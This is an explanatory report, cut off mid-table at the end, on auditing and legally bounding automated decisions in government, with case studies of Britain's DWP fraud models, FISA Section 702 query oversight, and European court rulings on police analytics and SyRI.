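# Auditing Automated Decisions in Government and Keeping Them Within the Law

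## Automated decisions in government and what it means to bound them by law

An automated decision system is software that makes, or materially shapes, a public body's decision about a person. Governments use such systems to grant benefits, flag suspected fraud, sort visa applications and search police data. Some are little more than checklists written in code, while others use machine learning, in which a program derives rules from past cases. All of them raise long-standing questions of administrative law about whether the public body had the power to decide this way, whether it kept within that power, and what the person can do if it did not.

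Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits and pensions to some 23 million people. Its use of automated decisions is among the better documented, partly because auditors and members of Parliament have repeatedly pressed it to publish more.

### Three kinds of system

The simplest kind of automated decision applies rules that people wrote in advance. For example, a payment stops if savings exceed a set limit. The same facts always give the same result, so a rule that misstates the law gives everyone it covers the same wrong answer. DWP uses such rules to help choose which claims to re-examine for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The scheme, Targeted Case Review, selects claims by "simple business rules" or at random, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's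 spending watchdog. A reviewer then asks the claimant for evidence and interviews them by telephone. Claimants who do not send the evidence within two weeks risk having their payments suspended. Reviewers completed about 1.15 million cases between August 2022 and March 2025, and Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect the scheme to reach millions of claimants.

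A statistical score replaces a written rule with an estimate. Developers give a learning program past cases with known outcomes, the program finds which combinations of features were associated with fraud, and the resulting model assigns each new case a probability. Someone must still choose the threshold above which the agency acts. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has scored requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants who cannot wait for their first monthly payment. Requests above the threshold go to a caseworker, and DWP does not pay until the caseworker responds. To guard against staff bias, DWP removes the scores and mixes in a control group of other requests before caseworkers see them. The caseworkers' decisions are then added to the data from which the model learns. Even if such a model is right on average about people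 who share certain features, it can be wrong about a particular applicant.

Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate new text, are the newest kind. The Home Office uses one to summarise asylum interviews. In a written answer of April 2026, the minister Alex Norris said the tool assists casework and cannot decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). In a pilot, specialists checked every summary before it was used and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete; 23% of those who used the remaining summaries were not fully confident in them, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. An official who relies on a summary may never learn what it left out. Developers can also connect a language model to other software so that it looks up records, fills in forms or sends letters over several steps without a person prompting each one. Such a system is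 usually called an agent, and its mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them.

### Who decides

A solely automated decision is one that a public body makes with no meaningful human involvement. In February 2026 Varma, a Finnish company that administers statutory pensions, adopted an automated procedure for decisions that end a self-employed person's pension insurance. Varma's *Adoption decision* (2026) lists the statutes behind the procedure, the managers who approved it and the arrangements for handling errors. Decision support is software that recommends, scores or sorts while an official formally decides. Much of this software flags cases for investigation, refusal or closer checking.

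The line between automated and human decisions is less clear than official descriptions suggest. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the British government's public register of algorithms, the Department for Work and Pensions says that humans make all payment decisions. Yet the same entry compares flagged requests with those "approved automatically". So humans decide the requests that the model flags, while software approves many others. This division is sensible because few people contest an approval, but it is hard to reconcile with the department's claim. How much a human must do for their involvement to count as meaningful is a separate legal question.

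Wording also matters because a definition limited to software that decides alone would miss two models at DWP. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That can be literally true even though the advances model, which uses machine learning, influences whose payments are delayed, because it refers requests to a caseworker for review. A month later DWP was testing an AI model to select Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making every decision, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

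### How much of it there is

U.S. federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) traces the reporting requirement to several executive actions and statutes. Of the 3,611 uses, 1,818 had reached the pilot or deployment stage, according to the Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Part of the rise may reflect better reporting, and part came from NASA, whose list grew more than twentyfold to 425, according to FedScoop.

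The figure is a poor proxy for automated decisions about people. It includes chatbots and summarising tools that decide nothing about anyone, while a fixed-rule program may not count as AI. Some gaps are deliberate. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), does not require agencies to list off-the-shelf commercial products individually unless the use is "high-impact". Agencies must still certify that such uses exist, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt even from that.

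### Where surveillance comes in

Data matching combines surveillance, which gathers data about people, with automated decision-making, which acts on that data. An agency compares its records with another body's and treats a discrepancy as a reason to look at the claim. Counsel, the barristers' magazine, describes DWP systems that compare the department's data with other agencies' data in this way. Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 takes the practice further. While the bill was before Parliament, the National Audit Office said its main measures included a power to compel banks to supply information that helps DWP verify a claimant's eligibility.

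A match of this kind gives the agency new information and flags the case for action in the same step. The law tends to have one set of rules for collecting and searching data and another for the decision that follows. A programme can comply with the first set but break the second, for example if the agency lawfully obtains a bank balance and then wrongly treats money in a joint account as the claimant's own.

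### Bounded by law

To be bounded by law, a system needs legal authority, limits on what it may do, and a remedy for people when it exceeds those limits.

Authority means that a legal provision allows the body to take the decision by the method it uses. DWP pays a contractor, TP, to do some of its case reviews, but TP's staff must hand over any case that needs a decision on entitlement, because they have no authority to decide on the minister's behalf. The same problem arises with software, because some provision must make a program's output count as the minister's decision. The best-known failure of this kind is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised debts against benefit recipients without a lawful basis.

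The legal limits on an automated benefit decision come from the statute that creates the benefit and from general law on equality, data protection and fair procedure. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) treats any payment at a rate other than the one in legislation as irregular, whether it is too high or too low, because it departs from Parliament's intentions. *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026), also from the National Audit Office, insists that innovation cannot compromise the Department for Work and Pensions' duty to administer benefits in line with legislation.

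Claimants can appeal against a refused advance in the ordinary way, and DWP has no separate process for decisions that began with the model. It is not clear that they can also use an appeal to challenge the model's flag. A claimant who receives the money late after an unnecessary check has no refusal to appeal against.

### Accountability, and four things people mean by transparency

Rules of this kind need someone to enforce them. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum may question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes accountability from just providing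 information. The consequences can be informal and need not come from the forum, as when auditors expose a problem and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

Two cases show how much the last element matters. Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using a machine-learning model that flagged people for benefit fraud investigations after journalists exposed it and the data protection authority stepped in, as Computer Weekly reported in *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. In Britain, the head of the National Audit Office has qualified DWP's accounts for 38 consecutive years because of fraud and error. DWP explains itself and the auditor passes judgement, but the problem has persisted under many ministers. The auditor has concluded that an error rate below 1% is not feasible under the present benefits system, and is now considering a more lenient threshold.

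Bovens also distinguishes transparency from accountability, since publishing information does not oblige anyone to scrutinise it. Scrutiny can also happen without publication. In a 2026 account of its dealings with DWP, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, said it had asked the department whether the advances model uses nationality as a risk factor. The IMA inspected classified material on site and was satisfied that the model does not. The public cannot check this conclusion, which also leaves open whether foreign nationals fare worse. Other features of a claim can correlate with nationality, and DWP's own analysis found that the model refers non-UK nationals too often.

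"Transparent" itself covers at least four demands, and a public body can meet one while refusing the rest. People may want to know:

- that a system exists and may affect them;
- how it works;
- why it produced a given result in one person's case;
- how well it performs across all cases.

DWP now has a public entry disclosing that the advances model exists. The Home Office tool for summarising asylum interviews had none, and applicants were not told of its use, according to the campaigning Open Rights Group. The rest is of little practical use if people do not know that such a tool is being used. David Nolan of Amnesty told Lighthouse Reports, speaking about Sweden, that people who do not know an algorithm flagged them can hardly challenge it.

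DWP discloses little about how the advances model works beyond its general type. It withholds the architecture, the training data and even how often the model is used, citing the law-enforcement exemption in freedom of information law. The department does not tell caseworkers when a referral came from the model. This keeps them from deferring to it, but it also prevents them from explaining to a claimant why her request was held up. The department has published a good deal about the model's overall performance.

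The usual argument for secrecy is that fraudsters would learn to evade the checks. That is a reason to withhold the model's features or threshold, but a much weaker reason to withhold results. DWP used this argument in 2024 to withhold its first fairness analysis, then published the next one in July 2025 and kept using the model.

### The case for automation, and some arithmetic

A fair assessment of automated decisions compares them with decisions by the officials whom software assists or replaces. The National Audit Office reports that mistakes and delays by public bodies led to £1.1 billion in benefit overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments in 2025-26. The rates have hardly moved since 2019-20. These figures do not separate human errors from faults in computer systems. The Department for Work and Pensions also overpaid £62 million by overlooking other benefits that its own records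 showed people were receiving, which computers are good at checking. Officials' reasoning is also hard to inspect. Two officials can read the same file differently, and neither may be able to reconstruct later why they decided as they did.

Auditors can test software in ways they could not test an official. They can run ten thousand old cases through it, change one fact in each and see how the results change. DWP compared the advances model with a random control group and found it about three times better at identifying fraud risk, which benefits the Treasury. Claimants benefit too, because the model and other data checks replaced a rule that every claimant attend an appointment in person before receiving an advance. The median delay for flagged requests that staff went on to approve was one day.

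But being able to test a system is useful only to the extent that the body using it runs the tests. DWP had enough data to check for unequal treatment by age, but not by the other eight characteristics that equality law protects. And each time the department retrains the model, the earlier results are from a version no longer in use.

Test results are also easy to misread. Suppose an agency pays 100,000 people and overpays 2,000 of them. Its system flags 5,000 people, 1,000 of them correctly.

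| | Overpaid | Correctly paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,000 flags, 4,000 (80%) are false positives, meaning that nothing is wrong with the flagged person's case. Overpayments affect only 2% of recipients, so checking 5,000 people at random would find about 100 of them, a tenth of the 1,000 the system finds. The system also misses half of all overpayments and flags about 4% of the people whose payments are correct. The agency could accurately cite the tenfold improvement to defend the system, and a claimant's lawyer could accurately cite the 80% to challenge it. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends largely on whether a flagged person is only asked for a payslip or has their payment stopped, which can leave them unable to pay rent.

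Real figures need to be read with the same care. In 2024-25, reviewers found something wrong in 20% of the Universal Credit claims they examined under Targeted Case Review, the same share as in the invented case. But DWP found errors in 24% of a random sample of claims drawn for its annual statistics, so on its face the targeting did worse than chance. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two rates are not strictly comparable, because the random exercise counts any error above 10p while the reviews look for larger sums. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't establish how much better than chance the rules are. The claim that the advances model is three times better than random selection is also hard to interpret without a base rate. If one request in fifty were fraudulent, 47 of every 50 flags from such a model would still be wrong.

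## How surveillance is authorised, logged and audited

Intelligence agencies and police forces searched large stores of personal data long before benefits offices began to score claims, and legislatures and courts have had more time to write rules for them. Some of the best-documented rules govern surveillance under Section 702, which Congress added to the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. Section 702 allows the government to compel American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

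The government may not use Section 702 to target Americans, a term that here covers US citizens, permanent residents and American companies. But when an American emails a foreign target, the agencies collect that email too. Most of the controversy is about what they may then do with it. FBI employees can search the collected data for an American's messages without asking a judge. This kind of search, called a query, uses terms such as a name or an email address.

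### Yearly approval by a court

In traditional FISA surveillance, a judge must find probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court instead approves the whole programme for up to a year at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications naming the kinds of intelligence the agencies will seek, along with procedures for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting information about Americans. The current certifications cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking.

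The court has eleven judges and works largely in secret. It can limit or end the government's use of its FISA powers, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026). Its yearly review matters mainly because the judges examine the agencies' conduct as well as their written procedures. In 2018 they found that the FBI had made so many improper queries that its procedures, as applied, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The government rewrote the procedures, and the court approved the new version in 2019. Two years later the court still described the FBI's problems as "substantial and persistent", according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s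 Querying Practices* (2025).

No target or affected American appears before the court, so Congress has tried to provide someone to challenge the government's case. A 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, requires the judges to appoint at least one outside expert for each yearly review unless they find a reason not to. In 2025 these experts warned that the new drug-trafficking certification could expose more information about Americans when the National Security Agency (NSA) screened foreign travellers, and the government responded by narrowing what the NSA could pass on. This account comes from the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal watchdog.

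### Targeting and minimisation

The court approves the targeting rules, and analysts apply them to individuals. Each target must be a foreigner who reasonably appears to be abroad and is likely to have intelligence of a kind the court has approved. Analysts may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading the messages of someone in the United States. According to the government's own assessments, the NSA complied with the targeting rules at least 99.82% of the time from 2021 to 2024, and the FBI at least 99.96%. If the NSA's rate applied to all of the 2025 targets, there would be up to about 630 mistakes.

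Minimisation rules limit how long an agency keeps collected data, who sees it and what they use it for. An analyst who writes a report must normally replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", unless readers need the name to understand the intelligence. Officials who receive the report can ask for the name, but must show why they need it. As an exception, agencies may keep evidence of a crime and share it for law enforcement.

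As a further limit, the FBI receives raw data only on targets relevant to a full national security investigation that is already open, which in 2025 meant about 3% of all targets. This control is more reliable than most because it doesn't depend on employees' judgement, and agents cannot misuse data that the FBI never received. Even so, that 3% is more than 10,000 targets, each with an unknown number of American contacts.

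### Reasons and approval before a search

An FBI employee may query the raw data only to find foreign intelligence. Specific facts must make it reasonably likely that the query will find some, and the search terms must be narrow enough to avoid pulling in much else. If a term is likely to identify an American, the employee must also write down the supporting facts and get approval before searching, except in an emergency. The 2024 law allows either a supervisor or a lawyer to approve, but as of October 2025 the FBI left approval to lawyers.

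The FBI took years to require a useful written reason for queries. Before 2019 it required none, and the court complained that this left the Justice Department's auditors with little to check. The FBI then let employees pick a reason from a drop-down list. In 2021 the court doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, so the FBI switched to free text. Employees could still write the explanation after running the query, as long as they did so before opening any messages. Since September 2023, they have had to write it before running the query. A benefits office that records its reasons as codes has the same problem as the drop-down list, because a code shows which reason an official selected but not which facts in the case supported it.

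The rules are stricter for politically sensitive queries. The FBI's deputy director must approve queries about politicians and the news media, and a lawyer must approve those about religious figures. Sensitive queries rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the rise to operational need and to employees' growing familiarity with the rules, but told PCLOB that it had not formally studied the reasons. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, declined an interview with the inspector general about these approvals. The inspector general did not try to compel one because Bongino had held the post for only a few weeks of the period under review.

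Batch queries come closest to automated decision-making. An employee can search for a long list of terms, such as every number in a captured phone, under a single justification. One misjudgement then affects everyone on the list, just as a misstated rule in a benefits program affects every claimant it covers. Justice Department reviewers traced tens of thousands of improper queries between 2019 and 2021 to batches. The FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more terms in June 2021 and for all batches in September 2023. Reviewers have found only a few improper batch queries since then, although the FBI ran about five times as many queries in batches in 2025 as in 2024.

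### The log, the audit and the reports

The FBI must log every query term that identifies an American, with the date, the employee's identity and the written reasons. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division must audit each of these queries within 180 days, and in practice they review them weekly. FBI auditors check the same queries. Previously the department audited only selected field offices, usually checking 90 days of searches, and some small offices went four years between audits.

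The log's accuracy depends on how employees label each search. In 2021 the auditors found more than 60,000 mislabelled queries. In over 90% of them, the employee had failed to mark an American's details as belonging to an American, so the extra protections might not have applied. After the 2024 reforms the auditors checked 10,667 queries labelled as foreign and found that 64, or 0.6%, were about Americans. That is a large improvement, but the audit meant to cover every query about an American still covers only those that FBI employees recognise as being about one.

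The Justice Department must report to the court every violation it finds, and it also reports to Congress. The FBI gives Congress a yearly account of any discipline. Employees who break the rules through negligence lose access until they retrain, and can eventually lose their posts. Suspected deliberate or reckless misuse goes to the FBI's Inspection Division. Certain members of Congress may attend the court's hearings or send staff, who must first accept Justice Department procedures that forbid note-taking and limit what they may discuss with colleagues.

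These audits have exposed serious misuse. In 2020 and 2021 they found queries about people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. None of these queries met the legal test. The inspector general credits oversight with exposing such cases and prompting the reforms. It is equally fair to say that auditors noticed a rise in improper queries in about 2016, and that the FBI needed about six years of court orders and internal directives before its record clearly improved.

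### What the figures can and cannot support

FBI queries about Americans have fallen steeply. Each figure below covers the twelve months to the end of November.

| Year | FBI query terms identifying Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

*FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, presents this as a 94% drop since 2022, though the figure has risen 34% since 2024. The figures count distinct search terms rather than searches, so ten queries for the same email address count once. That helps explain how Justice Department lawyers could audit 9,089 queries in the year from April 2024, far more than either of the last two figures in the table.

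An earlier drop in FBI queries about Americans is harder to interpret. FBI employees often search several databases at once. Until mid-2021 the software included Section 702 data unless they opted out, and many searched it without realising. The FBI then required them to opt in. Queries about Americans fell from 3,171,012 between January and June 2021 to 223,041 in the rest of the year, a drop that PCLOB staff put at 93%. But almost all of the queries in the first half of the year came from a few large batches that one user ran to look for potential victims of a Russian cyber threat. The FBI also began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches around the time it changed the default. The new default very probably helped, since it removed a known cause of accidental searches, but nobody can say how much of the drop it accounts for.

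The compliance rate needs similar care. PCLOB staff report that 98.66% of the audited queries in the year after the 2024 reforms followed the rules. The inspector general, their source for the figure, counted 127 violations in 9,089 queries, which comes to 98.6%. Of these, 68 failed the three-part test:

- 37 because of typing errors;
- 13 because the employee searched more widely than planned, usually by leaving out an approved limit;
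- 18 because the employee lacked sufficient facts.

Most of the other violations involved a missing approval, so the audits found few unjustified searches, and far fewer than in earlier years. However, the inspector general did not re-examine individual queries and relied on the Justice Department's legal judgements. The review covered a single year, which was too short for the inspector general to conclude that the problems were over.

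### Searches that left no record

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers noticed a feature in the FBI's main search system called the "advanced filter function". An employee who had run a query could open a list of people in contact with a foreign target, select one and read that person's communications. The software treated this as filtering results already on the screen. It did not require a reason or approval, and it kept no record of the filter's use.

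The lawyers told the court about the filter at once, but took until February 2025 to conclude that each use of it was itself a query. If the person selected was American, the FBI should have required written reasons and approval, logged the search and sent it for audit. The FBI switched the filter off, rebuilt it so that each use went through the normal steps, and switched it back on later in 2025. The filter had been available since 2014 and kept no record of its use, so nobody can work out how often employees used it to look for Americans.

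PCLOB staff judge that the privacy risk was minimal, because the filter almost always showed a subset of messages that the original query had already returned. The Justice Department thought that if the first query was lawful, most of the filtered searches would probably have met the legal test too. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because an employee may have had good grounds to search for a foreign suspect but none to pick out one of the suspect's American contacts. The second search would have needed a written reason and a lawyer's approval, which the first did not need.

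Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for stronger court control, is harsher. It concludes that the published totals for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete, so the true number of searches and the true compliance rate are unknown. The critics are right on this point, because the 98.66% figure covers only queries that the FBI identified, and the filter produced searches that the FBI did not identify.

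The Justice Department's lawyers had no direct access to the search system. They discovered features like this filter by watching FBI employees at work during visits and training sessions. Checking the log would not have revealed the filter, because it never wrote to the log. A benefits agency could have the same gap if caseworkers can sort claims by risk score or hide low-priority ones on screen, but the system records only their final decisions.

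### Too much oversight, or the wrong kind

Several FBI and Justice Department officials worry that the controls now deter legitimate searches. They describe "audit fatigue" among employees who must fill in a long form, wait for a lawyer and then face two audits. Some employees speak of "FISA jail" for those who make mistakes. Many queries return nothing, which makes the effort harder to justify. Some employees reportedly read through data by hand to avoid running a query, which is slow and could expose them to more of other people's messages than a narrow search would.

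If such fears are stopping useful searches, the harm could be serious. PCLOB staff say that queries about Americans have helped to avert threats to life and to bring hostages home. But there is little evidence of a chilling effect, and no one has studied why queries fell. Among the employees the inspector general interviewed, none who ran queries were reluctant to do so, though they had heard that colleagues were. Controls that stop careless queries and controls that frighten careful staff would both reduce the number of searches, so the total alone cannot show which is happening. Someone would need to review a sample of cases and check whether a search should have taken place.

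Critics want a judge to approve these searches, usually by issuing a warrant. They argue that an agency should not approve its own searches, and they cite the FBI's record. Just Security adds that a judge's approval would relieve the fatigue, since an agent with a weak case would face a refusal rather than discipline. The fall in queries also weakens the old objection that applications would overwhelm the courts. Most proposals would let the FBI first check whether an American had been in contact with a target, which would cut applications by 62% to 98%, according to government figures. In 2024 a warrant requirement failed in the House of Representatives by one vote.

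The main legal objection to requiring a warrant for queries is that the government already holds the data lawfully. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a query to the FBI obtaining a suspect's tax return from the tax authority, for which it needs no warrant. The surveillance court has repeatedly agreed that a query is not a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. A federal appeals court took the opposite view in 2019, and a trial court later held that the queries in that case were unconstitutional. A practical objection is that agents often run queries at the start of an inquiry, to test a tip or identify the victim of a hack, when they could not yet show probable cause. The proposals contain exceptions for some of these cases, and the strength of this objection depends largely on how wide those exceptions are.

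The FBI's history suggests a limit to what a warrant rule could do. From 2018 it needed a court order to read the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crime. By September 2023 it had never applied for one, although the Justice Department had reported several cases in which it should have. When the FBI reported no crime-only queries about Americans in one three-month period, the court said this "strains credulity". A judge would independently assess the searches that reached the court, but would have been no more likely than the auditors to learn about the filter.

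### A lapsed law and a watchdog without a quorum

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date to make itself reconsider the programme periodically. In 2026 it failed to agree on a renewal, and the section lapsed on 12 June. Collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire, and that the old rules and the court's oversight still apply to them. Lawmakers and their aides say the court approved another year of collection in March 2026, though the order had not been published by late June. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours reform, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

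In November the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill and pass it before the newly elected Congress takes office in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, writes that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees still backed an early renewal. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed early renewal without major reforms. Negotiators had not reached agreement by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, reports no later decision.

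The duty to audit every FBI query about an American had its own expiry date, 20 April 2026. The inspector general recommended that the Justice Department continue the audits after that date, partly because the FBI's internal audit office was short of staff and about to lose its contractors. An expiry date can force a legislature to reconsider a power, but it can also remove a safeguard while the power continues under existing orders.

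PCLOB, which is meant to have five members from both parties, was weakened at the same time. President Trump removed its three Democrats in January 2025, and by the April 2026 report only Beth Williams remained. Without a quorum, the board could not vote on the report, but staff could publish it because a full board had approved the project in December 2024. The report's facts are detailed and largely traceable to named documents, and nothing suggests that the missing vote makes them wrong, but the missing members would have added disagreement. In 2023 the board had split three to two in favour of having the surveillance court approve queries about Americans, with Williams in the minority. The 2026 report covers only changes since then and makes no recommendation on that question.

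### European limits on automated analysis

The American controls mostly govern who may search the data and why. Courts in Europe have also limited the software that analyses it. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking details to a national police unit, which compares them with databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The EU Court of Justice upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* in June 2022, but read it narrowly. Because the directive requires the criteria to be set in advance, the court held that it rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review.

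The judges were also concerned that passengers cannot effectively challenge a result if nobody can tell why a program flagged them. The court therefore required a person to check each match individually before the authorities act on it. It had good reason to, because human reviewers had rejected at least five of every six matches in 2018 and 2019. Passengers need not see the criteria while the authorities handle their case, but they must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue. A judge must then be able to examine the criteria, subject to an exception for state security. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a model that learns from past cases but stays fixed in use, with people approving each new version. The ruling does not directly govern software outside the passenger-data scheme, such as benefit fraud models.

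In February 2023, the German Federal Constitutional Court considered laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed the police to link their databases and search them for connections between people, places and events. Hesse was already doing this with software from the American company Palantir. The court accepted that the police may analyse data they hold, but treated the analysis as an intrusion separate from collecting the data, because software can produce new knowledge about people, including witnesses and others whom the police never suspected. This reasoning is nearly the opposite of the argument that the FBI may freely search what it already lawfully holds.

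The court held that the seriousness of the intrusion depends on the data and the method. If a law lets the police analyse large amounts of data by almost any method, they may do so only to avert a reasonably specific danger to especially important interests, such as a person's life. A legislature that wants a lower threshold must restrict the data or the methods. The court found both laws unconstitutional because they allowed analysis to prevent serious crime without requiring such a danger and placed few limits on the data or methods. It also warned that self-learning systems could be particularly intrusive, and that software from private or foreign suppliers carries a risk of hidden manipulation or access.

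The German states have mostly responded by rewriting their laws and keeping the software. The court struck down Hamburg's provision outright but gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own, which Hesse did that summer. Bavaria legislated for its Palantir-based platform in 2024. Baden-Württemberg's police signed a contract with Palantir before they had a legal basis for using the software, and the state parliament provided that basis in November 2025. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil liberties group behind the 2023 case, has also challenged the laws in North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria. The dispute is now more about how much the statute must spell out than about whether the police may use such software. Britain faces the same question over police facial recognition.

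### Surveillance controls and their counterparts

Most of the controls on Section 702 have a counterpart for automated decisions, but copying them directly would be a mistake, because surveillance usually depends on the target not knowing about it. The court's outside experts and the Justice Department's auditors partly stand in for people who cannot defend themselves against surveillance they have not been told about. A person refused a benefit at least knows the result, and can often spot a factual error faster than an auditor can. An agency that relies on internal audit and tells claimants nothing loses that check, usually without a comparable need for secrecy. Even justified secrecy need not be total, since cryptographers have designed records that let outsiders verify facts about secret orders without reading the orders.

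Case-by-case approval does not carry over well either. FBI lawyers can read a few thousand requests a year, while Britain's benefits department reviewed more than a million claims in under three years under a single scheme. At that scale, approval has to apply mainly to the system and each new version of it, much as the surveillance court approves procedures. Officials' time is better spent on cases where the system's output would harm someone.

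A query complies with the rules if the employee had a good enough reason to search, whatever the search finds. But an automated decision can follow every procedure and still be wrong about the person's income or address. A compliance rate like the FBI's would therefore be of little use for judging a benefits system unless auditors also checked whether its decisions were correct and whether its errors fell more heavily on some groups.

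| Control on surveillance | Counterpart for automated decisions | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly court approval | Legal authority and an impact assessment (a structured examination of risks and legality) before use | A major change to the system should trigger a new assessment, without waiting for the year to end |
| Targeting rules | Rules on whose cases the system may score or flag | The rules must also guard against unequal treatment |
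| Minimisation | Limits on what data the system uses, how long the agency keeps it and who sees it | The agency must keep enough for an appeal |
| Written reasons before a query | Recorded reasons for a flag or refusal | The person affected should normally receive them |
| Approval before a query | Human review before a harmful decision | Large caseloads rule out a lawyer for every case |
| Log of each query term | Log of the data used, the software version, the result and what the official did | The log must also capture filtering and sorting on screen |
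| Justice Department audit | Audit by someone who did not build the system | Auditors must test whether decisions are correct, and sample cases the system did not flag |
| Reports to the court and Congress | Public register of systems, published test results and reports to parliament | Publication should be the norm, with narrow exceptions |
| Expiry date for the power | Date by which the agency must justify the system again or switch it off | Safeguards must last as long as the system runs |

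## Establishing legal authority and assessing risk before use

Before a public body buys or builds an automated decision system, it needs to identify the law that allows it to use the system on the people and data involved. Authority to decide a claim does not necessarily cover obtaining the claimant's bank records, nor does authority to share records with the tax office necessarily cover scoring everyone in them. Once the body has found its legal basis, it has to assess what harm the system could do and whether the planned safeguards are adequate. European courts treat adequate safeguards as part of legality, so they can rule against a government even when a statute authorizes its system.

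### SyRI, a system with a statute

The Dutch government lost in this way over SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), which linked government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. SyRI received its own statutory basis in January 2014, according to The Hague District Court (2020). Dutch agencies had matched files for years before that. In a project launched in 2005, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of benefit recipients in 65 municipalities.

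A SyRI project began when two or more agencies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the social affairs minister to run one. A separate organisation combined their files, replaced names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. The model gave points for each sign of possible fraud, with more for rarer signs, and picked out anyone whose total reached a preset cut-off. The organisation then restored those people's names and passed their data to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which of them should get a "risk report" marking them as worth investigating. The report could not be the only basis for a penalty, but the minister could keep it for up to two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

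Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation challenged the law under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with that right only if the interference has a proper basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the problem was large enough to justify some intrusion. The state put welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros, which the claimants did not contest. The court also agreed that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked. It did not decide whether the statute was clear enough to count as a proper legal basis, because it found the law's safeguards too weak to justify the intrusion in any case.

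The government had refused to disclose the risk model, the signs of fraud it looked for, or the data used in any particular project, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also told the court that SyRI was only a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The judges said they could not check this because the state had not given them the information they needed. They accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed it.

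This secrecy made it hard to defend the system against the charge of discrimination. The government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court saw a risk that the model would connect fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. The court found that nobody could tell from the legislation whether this risk was under control, though it did not find that SyRI had actually discriminated. People were also poorly placed to object, because the law required only a notice in the official gazette when a project began. The government did not have to tell people individually that it had filed a risk report about them. They could ask to see their entry in a register, but had little reason to ask unless they already suspected they were in it.

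The law contained many safeguards, and the court explained why they fell short.

| Safeguard | Why the court found it insufficient |
|---|---|
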